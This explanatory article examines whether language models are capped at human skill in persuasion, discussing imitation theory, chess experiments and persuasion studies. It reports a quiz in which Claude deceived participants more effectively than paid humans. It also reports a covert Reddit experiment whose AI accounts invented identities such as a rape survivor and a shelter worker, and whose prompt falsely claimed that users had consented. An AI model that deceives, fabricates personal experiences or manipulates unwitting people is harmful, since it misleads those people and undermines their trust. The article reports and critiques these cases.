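# Language models against human baselines in persuasion and hacking

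## What an imitation ceiling is, and what a human baseline measures

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do agents, which are programs that use a model to write code and operate other software for a user. Researchers have compared these systems with people at two kinds of adversarial work, persuasion and hacking. In persuasion, a persuader tries to change the view of a person, called the persuadee. In hacking, an attacker looks for a way into a computer system, and in these studies does so under contest rules or with permission. AI companies and governments use such results to judge what harm someone could do with a new model.

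Some people expect language models to stop near the human level in persuasion and hacking because the models first learn from text that people wrote. Their claim, called the imitation ceiling, is that a system that copies people cannot do much better than the people it copies. Testing this claim requires a human baseline, which is the performance of a stated group of people on the same task. "Human level" has no definite meaning unless the group is named, since students, working professionals and champions may differ from one another by more than any of them differs from the model.

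### How developers make a language model

Training has three main stages, though developers mix and repeat them.

In pretraining, a developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty.

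Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting what people write. If 70% of the writers who reach a certain point in a sentence continue with something false and 30% with something true, the model minimizes its penalty by giving the false continuation a probability of 70%. Whether an argument convinces anyone or a piece of code runs affects the penalty only to the extent that it changes what people write next.

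Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the same penalty but changes the training text. The model still learns by imitation, but from examples of good work that the developer picks or commissions, such as helpful answers or records of an expert using software tools.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody needs to have written those outputs before. The source of the score matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the score. In other cases, the score comes from checking the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or an agent in a hacking contest submits the correct secret string.

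### The argument for a ceiling, and the three heights it could have

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make one of the strongest cases for a ceiling in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that imitation alone has not produced superhuman ability across many important subjects and probably cannot, because new theorems and technologies lie outside anything people have yet written down. In their example, an agent that learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. Moving from each way of thinking to the next took experiments on the world, and more text of the old kind would not have been enough. The same reasoning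 applies to persuasion and hacking. A text collection contains arguments that people have tried and break-ins that they have described, but not approaches that nobody has thought of.

There is also a proof. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered a group of *k* experts who produce the training data, each equally likely to have answered any given question, and a learner with unlimited data that copies their combined answers perfectly. Write *R* for the average score on the task, *f*ᵢ for one expert and *f̂* for the model. Then

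$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

Under these assumptions, a perfect copy of the mixture gives each expert's answers in proportion, so its score is the average of the experts' scores. That average can't exceed the best expert's score, and equals it only if all the experts are equally good.

"The ceiling" can mean three different limits, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. The lowest is an average-author ceiling, where the model can write and hack only about as well as the typical person whose text it learned from. Under a best-author ceiling, it can match the ablest person in the data but not surpass them. The highest is a best-combination ceiling, where the model can use everything that everyone in the data knew between them but can add nothing to it. No single person has ever known all of that, so a model at this ceiling might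 beat every living expert in an ordinary contest. Evidence that a model beats professionals therefore counts heavily against an average-author ceiling but hardly at all against a best-combination one.

### Why predicting people can take more than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting human text can be harder than writing it. He imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting it from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far beyond the model when the primes are large. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in the laboratory, and the model has to work out those results before reading them. Much other text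 took people hours or days to polish, and the model has to predict it word by word.

Yudkowsky's other main point is that predicting exactly which mistake a person will make requires a good deal more knowledge than making it. He compares someone who can do this to an actress who plays a character's errors correctly without being equally prone to them herself.

Commenters under the essay disputed how much follows. One agreed that the training task demands more than a human can do, but did not think this supported the title's claim about what the finished model *is*. Another exchange was about the difference between the best possible score on a task and the score a particular system will achieve. These objections leave intact the narrower but still useful claim that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That removes one reason to expect a ceiling,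 but it does not show that any model has passed one. It also leaves a gap between what a model can work out and what it writes. A model that could foresee a mediocre debater's every weak argument would produce those arguments when asked to continue the debater's speech, so something else has to draw out the extra ability.

### Averaging, and the chess players rated 1000

One answer to the proof, taking a majority vote, needs no new training. If three judges each decide a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. The gain depends on the judges making independent mistakes and each being right more than half the time.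 If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge. If their mistakes are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one judge.

Sampling from a language model at a low temperature can work like this kind of vote. Temperature is a setting that controls how software uses the model's probabilities to pick each token. At temperature 1, the software follows the probabilities unchanged, so an answer with a 60% probability appears 60% of the time. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most likely token, which is the one most of the imitated experts would choose. The proof above covers only temperature 1.

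Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models on games from the public server Lichess, excluding players above a set rating. The training data included the moves and outcome of each game, but not the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each model through 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1450 to 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead is expected to score more than nine points in ten games, so the first model was much stronger than the best player it had learned from.

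The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not pass 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, and other people's good moves can outvote random blunders. But a 2000-rated player is better because of knowledge that 1500-rated players mostly lack, and no vote among them will produce it. The moves in the data became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, mostly through large improvements in a few positions. The researchers say the result is not evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

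The best-author ceiling fails in at least one clean experiment, but only when the authors make different errors and their most common answer is the right one. Chess moves and many steps in hacking have right answers. It is less clear whether a vote among authors would help with persuasion, where the most common argument is often one the listener has already heard and rejected.

### Combining what different people know

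In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to cases where voting is not enough. They built a large network of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have seen them before, and generated training text from simulated experts who were each right about some facts and wrong about others. When each expert was right about 20% of the facts and the errors were independent, a model trained on text from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

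They then gave the experts specialties. With enough experts, a model could come close to perfect accuracy even though each expert was right about 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as experts wrote more about what they understood than about what they did not. Real text meets that condition unevenly. People who publish an account of a hack have usually got it to work, but people argue online whether or not they are good at it. A model might therefore learn hacking from text more reliably than persuasion, though the experiment tested neither.

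In the hardest test, no single expert could answer the questions, because each answer combined a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a crude statistical shortcut, and over 60% when the researchers let it write out the intermediate step. The model thus did better than any individual expert but stayed under the best-combination ceiling, since both facts were in the training text. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

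Only a little of this theoretical work bears on that highest ceiling. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a task on which blending observed patterns must score exactly 0%. A two-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind current language models, scored as high as 100%. This is evidence against the claim that the design can only recombine what it has seen. It doesn't show how often a large model trained on human text goes beyond recombination, and learning an artificial rule is very different from inventing a new method of attack.

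### Five routes past a person

Together, the theory and the training methods give five ways for a system to beat a human opponent. In each contest that follows, a win by one route may provide no evidence about the others.

1. Averaging out errors. The system makes fewer slips than the people it learned from, as the chess models did.
2. Breadth of knowledge. It can draw on law, medicine and ten programming languages within one task, where a human expert has one or two specialties.
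3. Throughput, meaning how much it produces in a given time. A system can write messages or test computers at a volume no person can manage, even if each single piece of work is ordinary.
4. Selection among many attempts. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 succeeds 64% of the time. This needs a way of telling which attempt was good. A hacking puzzle supplies one. Best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks one message out of several candidates, is the nearest equivalent in persuasion, and it works only as well as the reward model predicts real people.
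5. Reward for results. Reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that are rare in human text or absent from it.

Higher throughput does not raise the ceiling on quality. A model that writes as well as an average person but produces a thousand times as much is a serious concern for defenders, but it is still consistent with an average-author ceiling. Training that rewards results most clearly goes beyond imitation, and the best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. Yet *A ceiling for human expertise* observes that it gave its highest probability to the move a human professional actually played only about half the time, so playing well did not make it equally good at predicting strong players. Silver and Sutton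 cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from around a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more while a proof checker scored them, and became the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also warn of a second ceiling inside reinforcement learning. If a human rater judges an output before anyone has seen its consequences, the model cannot learn a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They want rewards based on those consequences, which can include people's reactions. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better guide to its quality than an expert who judges the recipe. In persuasion, this means rewarding a measured change in someone's opinion rather than a rater's view that the argument looks convincing. Success is easier to measure in hacking, because the attacker either gets in or does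 not.

### What a contest between a deployed model and people can show

The deployed systems in the comparisons below have all had training beyond pretraining, so none of the contests is a pure test of imitation. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* recounts the journalist Kelsey Piper's point that fine-tuning and RLHF make current systems more than next-token predictors. If such a system beats people, the win may be due partly to imitation, reinforcement learning, the software around the model, or all three. A loss may reflect a ceiling on imitation, or only a weak model, poor tools or a refusal to do the task. The choice of human opponents, discussed later, matters as much to interpreting the results.

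The words "below", "matches" and "exceeds" also need care, because each study observes a sample of people and a sample of model outputs, and the results would vary somewhat if the study were repeated. Researchers usually report the difference between the two averages (model minus human) with a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. The model exceeds the baseline if the whole range is above zero, and is below the baseline if the whole range is below zero. If the range includes zero, researchers call the difference non-significant.

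Suppose that a model changes the minds of 55 people out of 100, and human persuaders change 50 out of another 100. The model leads by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +19, so the data are consistent with the model being clearly worse than people, much better, or the same. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 2 to 8, and the model exceeds the human average. It may still be less persuasive than the best human persuader in the group, or than most of them. When a single model enters a single contest, the result is often only a rank among that day's entrants, with no interval.

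This is why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal". A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two things. To show that a model matches people, researchers must decide in advance the largest gap they would treat as unimportant, say 3 points either way, and then show that the whole interval falls within it. In the example above, that would take more than 2,100 people in each group, even if the two percentages were identical. If a study did not run such a test, "matches" can mean only that it detected no difference. The width of the interval gives an idea of how large a difference the study could have missed.

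## Personalized debates and other contests with lay persuaders

Many studies compare models with paid online participants from the general public. These lay persuaders are a fair proxy for the average internet author, so a model beating them is evidence that models aren't limited to the average author's skill at persuasion. It is much weaker evidence about how models compare with skilled persuaders.

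*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates held between December 2023 and April 2024. The researchers recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific, a company that finds research participants. Some participants debated each other, and the rest debated GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, so the results show what an early model could do.

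### How the debates worked

Participants first filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The website then matched each of them with an opponent and gave them a proposition to debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before learning which side they would argue. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a person or an AI.

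The experiment varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 3 design, with 50 debates for each of the 12 combinations. The opponent was a person or GPT-4, and either saw the participant's survey answers or did not. The topic came from one of three groups of ten, sorted by how strongly a separate sample of Americans felt about each topic. When GPT-4 had the survey answers, the researchers told it to use them to make its arguments more convincing. It had no other information about the participant.

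Salvi and colleagues measured the outcome as each participant's agreement with the opponent's side. They used the participant's rating, *A*, for people who argued against the proposition and 6 − *A* for people who argued in favour of it. Someone who argued for school uniforms and moved from 4 to 3 would rise from 2 to 3 on the new scale, one point towards the opponent. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a higher final score, adjusting for the score before the debate.

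The lay baseline was debates between two people who had no personal data about each other. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of a higher final score by 81.2% relative to that baseline (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 without the data (−16.2% to 77.3%) and 15.7% lower with human opponents who had the data (−42.2% to 23.0%). Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant, though the interval for GPT-4 without the data is also compatible with a large advantage.

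### What an 81% rise in the odds means

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If half of all people end a debate above a certain point on the scale, the odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. A rise of 81.2% multiplies the odds by 1.812, and the effect on the number of people depends on where the odds started:

| Share above the point after debating a person | Odds | Odds × 1.812 | Share above it after debating GPT-4 with personal data |
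|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.453 | 31.2% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.812 | 64.4% |
| 80% | 4 | 7.248 | 87.9% |

GPT-4 persuades about 29% more people than a human does in the middle row, and only 10% more in the bottom row. The phrase "81% more persuasive" would suggest that 81% more people change their minds, which is impossible in the bottom row because the share would be 145%.

Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a percentage of pairs, each made up of one person who debated GPT-4 with personal data and one who debated a human. Excluding pairs in which the two opponents were equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% and the human in 35.6%. These percentages restate the odds ratio, because 0.644 / 0.356 is about 1.81. Converting the confidence interval in the same way gives a range of about 56% to 72%. The conversion is exact only when there are two possible outcomes.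 On a five-point scale, it slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage. If equal numbers of people ended on each point after debating a human, the same rise in the odds would give GPT-4 about 62% of the untied pairs.

None of these figures measures how far people moved. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data led human debaters by 0.36 points on the five-point scale. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages behind this lead. People who debated another person ended 0.22 points further from their opponent's side, while people who debated GPT-4 with personal data ended 0.14 points closer. Individual answers varied so much that the 95% interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.05 to 0.33, so the average person facing GPT-4 may not have moved towards its side at all. More than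 half of the 0.36-point gap comes from debates between people, which hardened opinions. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the format is partly responsible, since participants wrote their own arguments before reading the other side's and may have persuaded themselves.

### Whether the personal data made the difference

The natural reading of these results is that GPT-4 won by tailoring its arguments to the person. But the baseline in both GPT-4 comparisons is a human opponent, and testing the value of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data against GPT-4 without it. The paper originally gave that difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

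That number was wrong. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis in *Author Correction* and found that personal data raised the odds by 48.7% (interval −2.9% to 127.6%, p = 0.07). The 81.2% advantage over people stands, but the experiment can't establish that the personal data caused it. GPT-4's writing style was also much the same with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the data may have changed which issues GPT-4 raised, though they had not tested this. A later experiment also tried personalization, with real Reddit users.

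The other differences between the 2024 preprint and the published paper are small. The preprint had 820 participants, because the researchers had finished only 110 of the 150 debates in which a human had personal data. Its estimates were +81.7% for GPT-4 with the data, +21.3% for GPT-4 without it, and −17.4% for humans with it. It presented the experiment as a 2 × 2 design, while the published paper treats topic strength as a third factor. For the topics people felt most strongly about, GPT-4 with personal data had an estimated advantage of 64.2%, but the interval, from −14.7% to 216.1%, is too wide to tell whether strong opinions offer any protection against persuasion.

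The human debaters had several handicaps. They received about $3.15 for completing the study, with no bonus for changing anyone's mind, and they had to type quickly. Many also argued for a position they did not hold. To check whether this mattered, Salvi and colleagues kept only opponents whose side matched their earlier opinion. The advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was then 122.8%, though the smaller sample widened the interval to between 6.2% and 367.3%. Insincerity is therefore an unlikely explanation for the advantage, but the check did not address the lack of a reward for persuading.

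About three in four participants who faced GPT-4 correctly guessed that they were debating an AI, and people who believed this agreed more with their opponent. It is unclear which came first. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may decide that an opponent with very good arguments must be one.

### Paid persuaders and a quiz with right answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave the human persuaders an incentive to succeed. An earlier version, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author, was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The newer title fits better because the results depend on the model and on what it argues for.

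The first of their two studies had 1,242 participants from Prolific. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. The quiz mixed general knowledge, trick questions with an invented option, and short-term forecasts, such as whether the stock market would rise. Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

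The main measure was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer:

| Persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | +10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | +7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

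Compliance includes people who would have chosen the recommended answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of influence. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Truthful advice raised this to 82.4% when it came from Claude and 78.0% when it came from a person. Deceptive advice lowered it to 55.1% when it came from Claude and 62.4% when it came from a person. Claude's deception thus reduced accuracy by about 15 points, roughly twice as much as a human persuader's.

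The advantage in deception is also more reliable. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the questions that nearly everyone could answer alone. Claude still led by almost 10 points when arguing for wrong answers, but its lead for correct answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant.

Their second study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with the humans from the first study on the two types of question that both studies included. Overall compliance was 62.6% for DeepSeek and 59.3% for people, a non-significant difference. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, compliance was 34.7% for DeepSeek and 28.2% for people, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker than the first because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. DeepSeek thus exceeded the paid lay baseline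 only when arguing for wrong answers, whereas Claude exceeded it for both right and wrong answers.

Claude's advantage also shrank over the course of the quiz. Its compliance rate was about 13 points above the human rate on the first question and fell by about 1 point with each further question, while the rate for human persuaders did not fall. Claude's decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had seen through a false claim, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, but compliance with human persuaders hardly changed after the same experience. Results from a single conversation may therefore overstate how persuasive a model would be to someone who talks to it repeatedly and can check its claims.

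### Why the models did better

Liu and colleagues examined whether the wording of the chats could explain Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people. It also hedged less and used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". Of the five text features the researchers tested together, only maximizers significantly accounted for any of Claude's lead, about 1.4 of the 7.9 points. Confident wording might therefore explain about a fifth of the advantage, but this is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and counted words without regard to context. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

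Length does not explain both experiments either. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. It still did better than they did when it had personal data. Both experiments used a timed, typed exchange with a stranger about a subject chosen by someone else. This format favours an opponent that can produce a relevant fact, or invent a plausible one, on any subject within seconds. A model could win through breadth of knowledge and speed alone, even if a well-prepared person could write a better argument.

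### Why pooled studies show almost no difference

Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI agents to be as persuasive as people overall. According to CityU, a university in Hong Kong, humans had a relative advantage in their effect on people's perceptions and intentions, which was larger among participants aged 25 to 40. But the AI agents in these experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so the average has limited bearing on language models.

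*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only direct comparisons between language models and people. It covered 12 results from seven papers, with 17,422 participants in total. Each result was measured with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The pooled value was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, this would be a lead of 1 percentage point, with a range from about −2.4 to 4.7. Measured in *g*, GPT-4's lead over human debaters when it has personal data is about 0.3, and Claude's overall lead over paid persuaders is about 0.4.

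Both of those experiments are among the seven papers, and they can be right even though the average is close to zero. If models led by 0.3 in half of all settings and trailed by 0.3 in the other half, the average would be zero even though no setting had a difference of zero. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation among the 12 results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance (*I*² = 76%). The interval around 0.02 shows how precisely they know the average, not the range of results that a new study might produce.

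The studies differ in the models, formats and outcomes they tested. Five of the 12 results are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are older than GPT-4, and seven are for single written messages, where a model cannot respond to a reader's objections. Some researchers measured a change in opinion, others measured whether readers thought a message would be effective, and Liu and colleagues measured choices with money at stake. The pooled data are too thin to confirm the reasonable guess that newer models in live conversation do best. When Hölbling and colleagues tested the type of language model, the format and the subject separately, none made a significant difference. When they put all three into one statistical model, conversation had a large advantage over single messages. However, they warn that this statistical model may be fitting noise, because it estimated six quantities from 12 results, and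 it also ranked the GPT-3 family above the GPT-4 family.

Chance can also make a single study overstate an effect, especially if its sample is small. With Salvi and colleagues' sample, an estimated advantage had to reach roughly 44% to be statistically significant. If the model's real advantage were 25%, any significant result in its favour would exaggerate it. In one standard check, Hölbling and colleagues found signs that smaller studies gave different results from larger ones, although they found no sign of missing studies in a second check. One small study stood out for its large effect, and they identify it as the personalized debates with GPT-4.

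Their literature search ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in the pool is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February of that year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since tested far stronger models against both expert and lay persuaders. The pooled average comes mostly from older systems, so it is a poor guide to how these newer models would perform.

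## The undisclosed persuasion experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The debaters and quiz takers in the previous experiments were paid and knew that researchers were studying them. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to measure how persuasive language models are when people don't know they are in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling the members or the volunteer moderators.

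On r/ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion and the reasons for it, and other users try to change the poster's mind. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, the poster replies with a mark called a delta. The poster therefore decides whether the persuasion worked. But a delta can mean a small concession or a complete reversal, and nobody checks whether the new opinion lasts.

### How the system wrote its comments

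The researchers described their methods and results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short extended abstract without authors' names. Their system handled each new post in six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest point at which one of the models' training data ended.
2. The system randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three AI conditions, balancing them by topic and by how hard the post was to read.
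3. In the personalized condition only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system generated 16 candidate replies.
5. A language model acting as judge compared the candidates in pairs, in a knockout tournament, until one remained.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, centred on about 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours.

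A member of the team also reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content. The researchers say they wrote none of the comments.

The models received only the post's title and text in the generic condition, and also the inferred profile in the personalized condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B generated the candidates in both. The third condition, called "community aligned", used only GPT-4o, after supervised fine-tuning on comments that had won deltas before the experiment.

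The system commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers left out posts that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the sample to 478.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% (13% to 25%) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% (12% to 23%) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% (5% to 14%) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
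| Human baseline | 2.7% (2% to 3%) | – | – |

The human baseline covers only direct replies to a post, which the forum's rules require to challenge some part of the poster's view. The researchers counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. This can inflate the human success rate, because the delta may have gone to someone else who joined the discussion later.

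To compute the percentiles, the researchers calculated each user's delta rate over the year before the experiment. "All users" means everyone who posted at least 30 comments on the forum in that year. "Experts" are the members of that group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. A percentile of 96.5 means that the condition's average rate was higher than the individual rates of 96.5% of the group.

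Personal data made no detectable difference. With about 160 posts in each condition, the 1.2-point gap between personalized and generic comments has a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +10 points. The corrected analysis of the GPT-4 debates also did not establish a benefit from personal data.

### The model trained to copy successful people

The fine-tuned condition is the most relevant to the imitation ceiling. Its model was trained on arguments that had changed someone's mind on this forum, yet it earned deltas about half as often as models without that training.

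Copying winning comments should make a model better than the average commenter but not better than the best. Suppose half of all comments come from people who win a delta 1% of the time, and half from people who win one 5% of the time. The average is 3%. Five out of six winning comments come from the better group, so a model that copied the winners and was as persuasive as the people it copied would win about 4.3% of the time. The fine-tuned model also fell between the average and the best among real users. It won deltas about three times as often as the average human comment, but about a quarter of the experts had a higher rate.

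The generic models did better than all but a few of the experts, so it seems unlikely that they were persuasive mainly because they resembled the forum's successful commenters. Developers train a general-purpose model on far more text than one forum contains, and also on human ratings of its answers. Either could help it write better arguments than those in the comments that won deltas in the past.

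The experiment can't show that imitation caused the lower score, because the conditions differed in more than the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned condition used GPT-4o alone, while the others drew on three models. Claude or Llama may have written better arguments than GPT-4o, and a mixture of models probably gave the judge a more varied set of 16 candidates to choose from. Testing GPT-4o alone without the fine-tuning would have separated these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

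Fine-tuning may also have taught the model the tone and length of winning comments without teaching it why they convinced those particular posters. The researchers used fine-tuning to match the community's writing style and unwritten rules. A calculation from the published rates gives a gap of 7.8 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.5 to 15. Controlled tests of training methods, covered in a later section, give better evidence on whether copying persuasive people works.

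### Problems with the human comparison

The researchers randomly assigned posts among the three AI conditions, so the differences between those conditions are experimental results. They didn't assign any posts to human writers. The human baseline comes from people who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to spend, and many of them may have quickly written a sentence or two. Each AI comment was the one a judge rated best out of 16 drafts. This best-of-n selection may account for part of the AI's lead over people who posted their only draft.

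The two rates also weight posts differently. The system wrote one opening comment per post, so every post counted equally in its rate. The human baseline pools comments from the whole community, so posts with more comments count for more. If one post has five human comments and another has 95, and each poster awards one delta, the pooled human rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%. But the average chance of earning a delta was 20% for a comment on the first post and about 1% for a comment on the second. Someone who commented once on each post, with average success on both, would have an expected rate of about 10.5%, and so could appear five times as persuasive as the baseline. Real posts may be less uneven than this, but the abstract doesn't compare AI and human comments on the same posts, which would remove the problem.

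The filtering in the first step could also matter, since people in the baseline may have been answering posts about recent news that the AI system skipped. The researchers did adjust for how soon a comment appeared, and their results held. The results were also consistent across topics and levels of readability.

Leaving out 583 of the 1,061 posts is a more obvious weakness. If stubborn posters delete their posts more often than open-minded ones, the remaining sample contains too many people who were easy to persuade. But this can't explain the whole gap. The published rates imply about 70 deltas across the 478 remaining posts, so even if the AI comments on all the missing posts had failed, the overall rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human baseline. For the fine-tuned condition alone, it would be about 4%, much closer to the baseline.

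The percentiles are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The interval for the generic condition goes down to 12%. Among experts, a rate of 9% was enough for the 75th percentile and 17% for the 96th, so the generic condition's true rank could be well below the one in the table.

Some of the AI accounts also lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which accounts claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A personal story can be strong evidence in an online argument, and an honest commenter can't produce one on every subject. Some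 human commenters may invent stories too, but nobody knows how many. The abstract doesn't report separate results for comments with invented experiences, so part of the AI lead may come from those inventions rather than from skill in argument. In the quiz experiment with paid persuaders, Claude's lead over people was also larger when it argued for false answers.

### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after collecting the data, and the moderators informed the forum on 26 April 2025. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people would have made the study unworkable, because people may behave differently when they know they are in a persuasion study. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who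 ask first, and that these researchers had manipulated members rather than just observing them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

The researchers maintained that the university's ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach. But a university spokeswoman told Vivian Ho of the Washington Post that the committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, though its advice was not binding (*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The Decoder reports that the researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and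 told it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands, and Reddit banned the accounts. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologized again and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

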